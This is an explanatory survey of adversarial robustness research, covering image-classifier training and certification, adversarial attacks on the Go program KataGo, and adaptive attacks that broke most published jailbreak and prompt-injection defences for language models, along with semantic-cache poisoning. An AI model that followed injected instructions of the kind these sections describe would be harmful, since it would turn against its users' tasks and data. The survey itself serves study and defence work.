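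One-step training has since become more dependable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half its runs. After the researchers added a safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network reached 50.45 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255. The only method that did better in their comparison used several inner steps and took several times as much computation.

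Measured robustness also depends on the test attack. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had a robust accuracy at 8/255 of 51 per cent under 50-step PGD and 42 per cent under AutoAttack. Both attacks had the same perturbation set, so the 9-point difference came entirely from AutoAttack searching that set more effectively.

### Would a larger model and more data be enough?

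By 2023, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen from the 46 per cent of Mądry and colleagues to 71 per cent, mostly through larger networks and millions of synthetic training pictures from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far this could go. They trained convolutional networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures, using seven generator settings of different quality. From these runs they fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For a perfect generator it is

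loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the developers scale up, but slowly. Halving both takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many pictures, and therefore more than 350 times the computation. The last term, 0.48, never shrinks. In their data, a loss of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent, so the formula predicts a plateau there.

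The formula also implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size and gained about one percentage point in robust accuracy. Their largest run used 500 million training samples and set a record of 73.71 per cent robust accuracy, with 93.68 per cent accuracy on ordinary pictures.

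They estimated that matching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. Their own record took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes the same kind of network and training method. They concluded that progress would have to come from better algorithms and architectures.

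Accuracy may stop at 90 per cent because some attacked pictures are hard even for people to label. The researchers took the 2,629 test pictures that their best model got wrong after AutoAttack altered them, and showed them to three members of the team and to GPT-4. The three people labelled about 64 per cent correctly on average, which was 25 per cent below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. If they labelled all the other test pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted plateau.

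The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because too few raters could find the labelled object in them. Some had become unclear. For 39 per cent of the invalid pictures, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, typically because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fixed-label problem with handwritten digits, and here it occurs in photographs at the standard limit of 8/255. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 per cent and the human estimate to 96.46 per cent.

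Both figures are 90 per cent, which is suggestive, but the human figure comes from three raters on the research team. The attack targeted the network, not the people, so the human figure measures how many pictures still show their original object. A more robust network would face a different set of altered pictures, and the share that no longer show their original object could change. Even so, part of the missing accuracy is clearly due to an error in the test, which no training method should be expected to remove.

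### The best results since then

Researchers usually compare robust image classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to every entry. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's newest entry dated from 2024. The top entry for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step after adversarial training. It measures the average of each internal feature over the training set, then replaces values close to that average with it. This stops small variations, which an attacker could otherwise add up, from passing through the network.

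Work outside the leaderboard has reached similar levels with other methods. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. Their large transformer reached 72.17 per cent on CIFAR-10 after standard training, and five times as much training added 2.8 points. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) shows what the field had achieved on ImageNet a few years earlier.

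| Test and limit per pixel value | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | *MeanSparse*, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, 2022 | 72.34% | 41.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | *MeanSparse*, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

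ImageNet results improved by 20 points in two years, while CIFAR-10 results have moved by less than two points since the work of Bartoldson and colleagues. Recent work on CIFAR-10 has done more to reduce the network size and training data needed. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (June 2026) reported adding noise and a smoothing filter in front of an adversarially trained network. This combination beat the previous best result without post-processing by 0.6 per cent, using a network about half the size and a sixth of the synthetic data. Part of the benefit comes from the noise, which makes the attacker's gradients unreliable. The filters raised robust accuracy by 6 to 9 per cent under standard AutoAttack, but by only 2 to 6 per cent under a more compute-intensive version that averages over many draws of the noise.

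Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories of small pictures. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, though all the ImageNet comparisons were exact. The ImageNet leader scores 78.80 per cent on ordinary pictures, compared with 91 per cent for the best undefended model of any design. If attacks are rare, a robust model could therefore make more mistakes overall than an undefended one.

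### Language models that sort text

For text, researchers can restrict the attacker to adding a short string. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) used this restriction to study how robustness changes with model size. The study covered two families of open language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most of the experiments turned the models into classifiers, because a classifier's mistakes are easy to count. The six classification tasks included detecting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, judging which of two replies was more harmless, and checking whether two passwords matched. A seventh task measured whether the models refused harmful requests.

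All three attacks added a string to the end of the text. One tried random strings, another used the model's gradients to improve the string, and the third built it up piece by piece from the model's outputs. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

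Their adversarial training works like the image version but attacks less often. In each round, the algorithm attacks 200 examples using the current model, adds them to a pool, and trains on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Further rounds brought it below 5 per cent for models of every size, usually with no loss of accuracy on clean text. The protection also held against a stronger version of the attack used in training. Larger models needed fewer rounds and examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required more.

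Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needed for a 2 per cent success rate against Pythia models on the spam task, after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph of the attacker's computation against the defender's, with logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender uses four times as much computation, the attacker needs only twice as much to keep the same success rate. At any fixed model size, doubling both sides' computation therefore favours the attacker.

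The comparison changes if the defender can also use a larger model. As size increased, the curves moved in the defender's favour, and if that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more resources than defending it. This extrapolates from results on classifiers, mainly on one task. A more efficient way to find training attacks could also help the defender, while a better attack could reduce or reverse that advantage.

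Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) reanalysed the Pythia spam data and found that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10 per cent grew with model size N as N^0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. As a share of the original training computation, it fell from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for one with 2.6 billion parameters. The strength of the test attack stayed fixed, so this result doesn't contradict the attacker's advantage when both sides use more computation. The exponent may be too low, because the smaller models went through more rounds of training.

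### What can a certificate prove?

Robust accuracy is an average, so it can hide groups of inputs that are much easier to attack. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, demonstrated this by deliberately mislabelling 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, chosen because they seemed easy to flip. After adversarial training, they took the pictures whose wrong labels the network had learned and searched for changes of up to 8/255 that would restore the right ones. They succeeded for 91.10 per cent of these pictures, compared with 36.82 per cent for attacks on ordinary pictures. The network's robust accuracy on the test set hardly changed, so it did not reveal these weak spots. The 91.10 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often such weak spots occur naturally, because mislabelled pictures are unusual and an attack that pushes them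 back towards what they really show has an advantage.

A certificate concerns one input. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample within the stated distance refutes it, whereas a model with a reported robust accuracy of 75 per cent is expected to fail on some inputs. Some certification methods calculate, layer by layer, how far a change could spread through the network, but they depend on the network's design and are hard to apply to large networks. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier because it only requires running the classifier and counting its outputs.

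The method adds random Gaussian noise of spread σ to every pixel value, asks the classifier for a label, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The most common label becomes the answer of the smoothed classifier. Let p be the probability of that label under the noise. If p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58.

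The formula comes from the worst arrangement of labels. Adding noise to a picture gives a cloud of points around it, and an attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud by the same distance. This does the most damage when all the points with the winning label lie on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. For that side to contain a share p of the cloud, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the picture, so the winning label keeps its majority until the attacker has moved the picture that far. No other arrangement lets an attacker succeed with a smaller change, so the guarantee holds without any knowledge of how the classifier works.

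Nobody knows p, so the method estimates a lower limit for it from the votes. Certifying a large radius requires showing that p is very close to 1, which takes many votes. With σ = 0.25 and 99.9 per cent confidence, a thousand runs can certify a radius of at most about 0.62, and a hundred thousand runs about 0.95, even if every noisy copy gets the same label. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with up to 100,000 runs each took more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, or about 110 seconds per picture.

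Several methods reduce the number of runs by stopping once the estimate is stable or by using fewer runs for easy pictures. RRISE instead trains a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean picture in a single run. The researchers measure how much this network overestimates p on a separate set of pictures, then subtract a safety margin from all its later predictions. The share of test pictures with a correct, certified answer was within 0.84 percentage points of the share under full sampling. The second network replaced up to 10,000 runs per picture, and after about 100,000 pictures it had saved as much computation as its training used.

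The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. In ordinary smoothing, the stated confidence applies to any picture the defender certifies, because only the noise is random. Park and colleagues prove their guarantee for pictures drawn at random from the same source as the calibration pictures, and an attacker does not choose pictures at random. Their certificate also describes how the slow, smoothed classifier would answer near a picture, so it does not guarantee that the fast network will give the same answer when an attacker submits an altered picture.

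Even a full certificate covers only changes whose Euclidean length is within its radius R. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74, three times the radius of 0.58 in the example above. That radius covers every attack on the picture only if each value can change by less than about 2.7/255. The certificate gives no protection against a rotation or any other alteration that moves the picture farther than R. It also does not establish that the label is right, because a classifier can give the same wrong label to every noisy copy and receive a large certified radius for it. Pictures on which no label wins a clear majority get no certificate, and the operator has to decide what to do with them.

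## Does training on known attacks protect against unknown ones?

A real attacker can use perturbations outside the set used in training. In experiments on image classifiers, a Go program and language models, training on known attacks gave some protection against unfamiliar ones, but that protection rarely held against an attacker who could keep searching for new attacks.

### Trade-offs between perturbation types

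Training on many types of attack at once does not always protect a model against all of them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that, for some data, any model robust to one type of attack must be vulnerable to another.

In their example, each input belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability and has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the class label in most inputs, say 95 per cent, and is the opposite in the rest. Each weak feature is the label multiplied by a small number η, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If d is 3,072 and η is 0.036, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all of them has the same sign as the label about 98 per cent of the time.

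Suppose one attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or about 0.07. This is far too little to reverse the strong feature, but it can move the average of each weak feature from η to −η, so that together they point to the wrong class. A second attacker can change any features as long as the changes add up to at most 2. This attacker can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1 but can hardly affect the sum of the weak features, which averages about 111. A classifier can resist the first attacker by using only the strong feature, or the second by using only the weak ones.

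The proof, in the full version of the paper, shows that no cleverer classifier can resist both:

1. The first attacker takes an input of class +1 and shifts its weak features. The result has a strong feature typical of class +1 and weak features typical of class −1.
2. The second attacker takes an input of class −1 and reverses its strong feature. The result again has a strong feature typical of class +1 and weak features typical of class −1.
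3. The two results have exactly the same distribution but opposite correct answers. If a classifier answers "+1" for 70 per cent of such inputs, it is right 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second.
4. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the classifier's accuracies against the two attackers add up to at most 1.

The average accuracy therefore cannot exceed one half, which a classifier can reach by always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for small pixel changes and rotations. In that case the second attacker moves the strong feature to another position, where it is hard to tell apart from the weak ones.

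The trade-off is milder on photographs, which are much more complex than these data. Tramèr and Boneh trained separate CIFAR-10 networks on pixel changes of up to 4/255, on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels, and on both kinds of attack. When training on both, they used whichever attack was more effective on each picture.

| Training attacks | Accuracy under pixel changes | Accuracy under rotations and shifts | Accuracy when the attacker picks the worse type for each picture |
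|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Both | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Without any trade-off, a single network could have reached 71.0 per cent in the last column. Training on both attack types lowered that figure by about five points, while leaving one out brought it close to zero. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of attack types, because training has to run every attack on every picture.

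Even a network trained on both rotations and pixel changes was weaker against mixtures of them than against either alone. An attacker who combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes reduced its accuracy from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent. On handwritten digits, the same kind of mixture reduced accuracy from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent. The attacker had to split one allowance between the two types, so the gain came from mixing them, not from larger changes.

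### Training for attacks that nobody has listed

Developers can train on one much broader set of image changes instead of adding more attacks to the list. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) aimed to include every change that a person would not notice. No formula describes that set, so they approximated it by measuring how much a neural network's internal activations differed between two pictures. They then showed people pairs of pictures, each for one second, and asked whether the two were the same. Across different kinds of attack, the difference in activations had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who said the pictures differed.

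Perceptual adversarial training uses the usual training loop but limits the perceptual distance between the original and altered pictures instead of the change in each pixel. Tests on a hundred ImageNet categories used five attack types that the network had not trained on, including spatial distortions, recolouring and changes based on JPEG compression. When the attacker could use any of the five, the network classified 32.5 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 12.3 per cent for the best network trained on a single attack type. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 72.6 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent for an undefended network.

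However, the perceptual set contains most of the changes that the five types of attack can make, so they were largely familiar from training. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked the network from within the perceptual set, using a more thorough search than in training, its accuracy fell to 2.4 per cent. Training on a broad set had given the network some robustness to many narrow attacks, but very little to the worst change in that set.

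Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, tried to make protection extend beyond the training set S. Their method, variation regularisation, adds a second term to the training loss. If h(x) is the list of scores that the network computes for a picture x, then

loss = worst loss for any x′ in S(x) + λ × [ largest distance between h(x′) and h(x″) for any x′ and x″ in S(x) ]

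The number λ sets the weight of the new term, which penalises a network when permitted changes can move its scores far, even if its answer stays correct. The researchers proved that the extra loss under a larger, unforeseen set is at most a constant times the distance the scores can move across that set. Developers cannot measure this distance for a set they don't know. But if the distance never exceeds some fixed multiple of the distance across S, reducing the distance across S also limits the extra loss from the larger set.

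Such a multiple exists for linear models when the attacker can change the input only by a limited amount. For deep networks, the evidence is only experimental. Across 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks trained with a per-pixel limit of 8/255, doubling the limit multiplied the distance by at most 1.72. For networks trained on changes of limited Euclidean length, adding attacks with a per-pixel limit multiplied it by up to 16. For the networks trained with a per-pixel limit, adding attacks of limited Euclidean length did not measurably increase it. How far the guarantee weakens therefore depends on which attacks the developers trained on and which new ones appear.

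In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker could use larger pixel changes than in training, changes of limited Euclidean length, spatial distortions or recolouring. Variation regularisation raised accuracy against the worst of these from 2.48 to 12.59 per cent, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 82.83 to 72.91 per cent. It worked better when combined with perceptual training, raising accuracy under the thorough perceptual attack from 9.8 to 30.8 per cent with no loss on ordinary pictures.

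A year later, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against a much broader set of attacks: nine types at 20 strengths each, 180 in total. A model's score on each attack is its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a small network trained on exactly that attack, so a score of 100 means that the model did as well as that network.

The best average score over all the attacks was 67.76, so training carried over to many attacks that the models had never seen. But the best score on a model's worst attack was 3.30, from a model that combined perceptual training with variation regularisation. Dai, Xiang and colleagues later quoted this figure as 3.30 per cent robustness, but it is the model's accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's. If the specialist classified half the pictures correctly, the model classified 1.65 per cent correctly.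 Guessing among ten categories would give 10 per cent, so every model did worse than guessing on its worst attack.

Testing a network against the worst of 180 attacks is severe, but an attacker who can try them all will choose that one. The methods that raise robustness to a known attack also did little for this worst-case score. In further experiments with perceptual training, a million extra synthetic pictures improved the average score but not the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became weaker against elastic distortions, which stretch parts of a picture. Larger networks generally scored lower than small ones on both measures.

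### New attackers against a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97 per cent of games. The attacker plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misevaluates groups of stones that form a ring and fails to detect that such a group is about to be captured. One of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer's help. Go should be easier to defend than images or text, because the best programs play far better than people, the rules allow only a limited number of moves, and the winner is never in dispute.

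Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, asked whether developers could repair this weakness. They examined three defences:

- **Training on known positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at most a few tenths of a per cent, from positions that showed the ring attack.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against the current attacker, trained the attacker against the improved program, and did this nine times.
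- **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

After the first defence, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. After the second, it lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. The researchers then trained new attackers, which could run the defended program's network on any position but could not see its parameters. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move and plays better with more search, so the table gives the search size.

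| Defence | New attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 version | A new trick without rings | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 version | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 version | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack learned separately | 512 | 81% |
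| Nine rounds | Ring attack learned separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Training these attackers took much less computation than training the programs they beat. The attacker that used the new trick needed 6 per cent as much as its opponent, and the one from the final round needed 26 per cent. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the first two attackers in the table to the training data. The researchers responded with the attacker in the third row.

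Most of the successful attacks were variants of the original that changed the size of the ring or the arrangement of stones inside it, in ways that make little difference to a human defender. KataGo learned to handle each variant it met but not the general rule that a ring can be captured, which amateurs pick up easily. The transformer also lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it, so convolutional networks cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the practice games are a cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

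Training the program to resist any fixed attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The researchers therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, if someone finds a faster way to generate varied attacks.

### Twelve language-model defences

Many developers of language-model defences have tested them only on fixed collections of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task.

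The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients computed from the model's internals. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each successful attack. The third used a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they expected to work best.

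| Class of defence | How it works | Attack success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markers that emphasise the user's task or forbid harmful answers | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: 95% or more; RPO: 98% |
| Training | Trains the model further on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate detector to block suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: 90% or more; PIGuard: 71% |
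| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden test that injected instructions are likely to disturb | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: success in every case |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because each defence was tested roughly as in its original paper. Most of those papers had reported success rates near zero.

The clearest test of training is MetaSecAlign, a version of the open 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 that was trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers reported a 2 per cent attack success rate on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. Nasr and colleagues measured 5 per cent for one such attack, compared with 35 per cent for the original Llama. But the training gave almost no protection against new attacks. The attacker that rewrote its earlier attempts succeeded 96 per cent of the time against the trained model and 100 per cent against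 the original.

Nasr and colleagues compare training language models on known attacks with training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks. Generating new attacks during training would help only against the kinds of attack that the training algorithm can find. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable than those on image classifiers, so the same training method would miss many attacks that people can find.

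The human contest supports this. The researchers compared people with the automated rewriting attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded, while the automated attack succeeded on 69 per cent. The comparison favours people, since many participants tried each combination and the automated attack had a single run. But the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75 per cent, still more than the automated attack.

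Filters stopped some attacks but also disrupted honest users' work. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, reduced the automated attack's success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100 to 71 per cent, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74 to 39 per cent. Many successful injections looked like routine office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would block even more legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a larger defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

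### Do these tests overstate the risk?

One reply is that most attackers have fewer resources than these tests assume. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computation, to test whether a defence could be broken rather than how much work it would take. Someone who hides instructions in a web page may never see how a particular assistant reacts, and so may be unable to refine them. *RAISED* (October 2026), which presents a training method, makes claims only for this situation and treats an attacker who can query the defended model repeatedly as a separate problem. It reports an adaptive attack that made no progress in most cases, but does not count this as evidence of robustness because the attack's search had received no useful feedback.

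This reply is reasonable for an organisation that mainly faces opportunists. It is weaker for a widely available model, because an attacker can buy access, practise until an injection works, and use that injection on other people. Fixed tests are also a poor guide to choosing a defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences, including MetaSecAlign, and found that a defence chosen for its score on fixed attacks can fail once the attacker adapts.

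Another reply is that training makes attacks harder even when it doesn't prevent them. MetaSecAlign raised the median number of queries before the first successful attack from 14 to 37, but a program can send 37 queries in minutes. The Go experiments show a larger effect. The separately learned ring attack won 81 per cent of games when the defended program used 512 search steps per move. With 4,096 steps, the attack won 4 per cent, even after training for the equivalent of about 1,400 days on one graphics processor. Still, the attacker from the final round won 42 per cent of games against a far deeper search, so the protection depended on which attacker the program faced.

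Some defences from 2026 have held up better, and the strongest result comes from a check outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets the model had been told to protect. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that inspected each answer before the user saw it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Such code can work well when developers know exactly what must not appear in an answer, but they have no comparable rule for harmful advice, which can be worded in any way.

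*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines protective prompts with a proven limit on what injected text can authorise. The prompts stopped 94 per cent of fixed injections and did only modestly worse against adaptive ones. None of 12 adaptive attempts to authorise an action succeeded. In one group of tests, though, the attacker had to work out from an ordinary-looking answer whether an injection had succeeded, which makes adapting harder.

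The most capable models have also become harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the models it tested. When the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, the model resisted 87 per cent of adaptive attacks with up to 150 queries, but 66 per cent at the full query budget. Less capable attackers succeeded less often, so a model that isn't updated after release is likely to become easier to attack as better attacking models appear.

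## Can the right responses be worked out and stored beforehand?

A defender can supplement training with a response table, which stores fixed responses. The simplest tables pair exact inputs with answers. Others hold signatures (patterns of bytes or text that mark an attack), pictures with precomputed labels, or known jailbreaks that a program checks each request against. Tables work well against attacks the defender has already seen, and good ones also stop many variants. But no table can list every attack, so a useful one must also match inputs similar to its entries, and attackers can then target how it measures similarity.

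### Counting the entries

With an exact table, a program computes a hash of the input (a short fingerprint of the data), looks it up and returns the stored response. The lookup takes almost no time, and the defender can check every response in advance. The defender can also fix a mistake by editing one entry, without retraining or affecting other inputs. The corrected entry then stops an attacker from reusing the same input.

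The attacker's answer is to change one pixel, after which the input no longer matches. In a CIFAR-10 picture, each of the 3,072 values can move by up to 8 levels in either direction, which gives 17 options per value. The number of permitted variants of this one picture is therefore about

17³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁷⁸⁰

Text has fewer variants, but still far too many to store. If an attacker adds 20 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible endings to a single request, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Storing entries only for the variants that fool the model hardly helps. If one variant in a billion billion did so, the picture would still need 10³⁷⁶² entries and the request 10⁷⁶.

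Storing one correction per type of attack doesn't avoid the problem either. Ren, Wang and colleagues point out in *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) that attackers tailor the noise to the individual picture and the model, so their defence works out a separate way of removing noise for each face.

### Similarity works for both sides

Most tables that go beyond exact matches use embeddings. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and inputs with similar content get similar lists. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the usual procedure for language models:

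1. Collect known attack prompts and store their embeddings.
2. Compute the embedding of each new prompt with the same network.
3. Measure how close it is to the stored ones, for instance by the angle between the two lists.
4. Flag the prompt if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

The defender can add new attacks at any time without retraining the model. A lower threshold catches more variants but also flags more harmless prompts.

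An attacker can try to reword a known attack until it falls below the similarity threshold, or to create an input that matches an entry it shouldn't. Semantic caches, which many companies use to save computation, are vulnerable to the second method. *LaCache* (2026) explains that such a cache returns a stored answer when a new question is close enough to an earlier one, and otherwise runs the model and stores the result. An attacker may be able to plant a malicious answer that the cache gives to someone else. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) reports a hit rate of 86 per cent for an automated attack of this kind.

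The same paper compares embeddings with cryptographic hashes. Changing one character of a text completely changes its cryptographic hash, so an attacker would struggle to produce two texts that match, but the hash is useless for recognising variants. An embedding barely changes when the text changes slightly, which makes stored answers reusable but also makes false matches easier to find. A stricter threshold reduces this risk but also produces fewer useful matches.

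### A database of 50 billion pictures

Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues ran the largest test of a lookup table for images in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019). They reasoned that an attacked picture differs from anything a camera could produce, so a classifier should do better on the real pictures most like it. Their system finds the 50 nearest pictures in a database, looks up the classifier's precomputed predictions for them, and averages those predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones. The search takes milliseconds even among billions of pictures.

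The test used ImageNet pictures and changes whose Euclidean length was 6 per cent of the picture's. The attacker did not know about the defence and computed the changes using either the defended classifier or a smaller network.

| Database | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy, attack computed on the same classifier | Accuracy, attack computed on a smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
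| 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 1 billion pictures with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion pictures chosen at random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

The billion relevant pictures did better than the 50 billion random ones, though the researchers stored the larger set in a more compressed form, which may explain part of the difference. Within one type of database, each doubling in size added a fixed number of percentage points. Going from 1.3 million pictures to a billion, which is nearly ten doublings, raised accuracy in the third column by 17.6 points, or about 1.8 per doubling. At that rate, reaching 68.1 per cent under attack would take about four trillion pictures. This is a rough estimate, because the 1.3 million and the billion pictures come from collections that differ in more than size.

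Dubey and colleagues then designed attacks against the search itself. These attacks change a picture so that its internal features no longer resemble those of its proper neighbours. When the attacker had the same database and network as the defender, the defence gave only limited robustness. When the attacker had a different database of the same size, accuracy held up if the two databases shared few pictures, but fell rapidly as the overlap grew.

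The researchers suggest keeping the choice of pictures secret, since an attacker would struggle to assemble the same hundreds of millions. A secret selection is easier to replace after a leak than a secret method. But the pictures came from public posts, and an attacker doesn't need all of them. The defence also lowered ordinary accuracy by eight points. The main results come from a ten-step attack that was not designed to account for the defence, so they do not measure worst-case robustness.

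### How many mistakes can an attacker force?

Network security has used tables of attack signatures for longer. A classic signature is a set of byte patterns, and a scanner blocks any data that contains all of them. In the 2000s, researchers built systems that learned signatures automatically from samples of worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) observed that the first such systems were highly successful because every copy of a worm was nearly identical. Attackers had no reason to vary their worms until these systems were in wide use.

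Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved a limit on how well any system that learns attack signatures can do once attackers vary their attacks. In their setup, the true signature consists of n patterns. The attacker adds decoys for each pattern so that the learner faces r candidates that look equally likely, which makes rⁿ possible signatures. The learner labels one piece of data at a time and then finds out whether it was right.

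The attacker can send data that contain half of the remaining candidates for one pattern and all the candidates for the others. The data are malicious only if the true pattern is in that half. Nothing the learner has seen favours either answer, so whichever one its rule gives, there is a possible signature that makes it wrong. The correct label then eliminates half of the candidates. Repeating this forces log₂ r mistakes for each pattern, and in total at least

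n × log₂ r

With 10 patterns and 1,024 candidates for each, the attacker can force 100 mistakes. If the learner makes random choices, the attacker can still force 50 on average.

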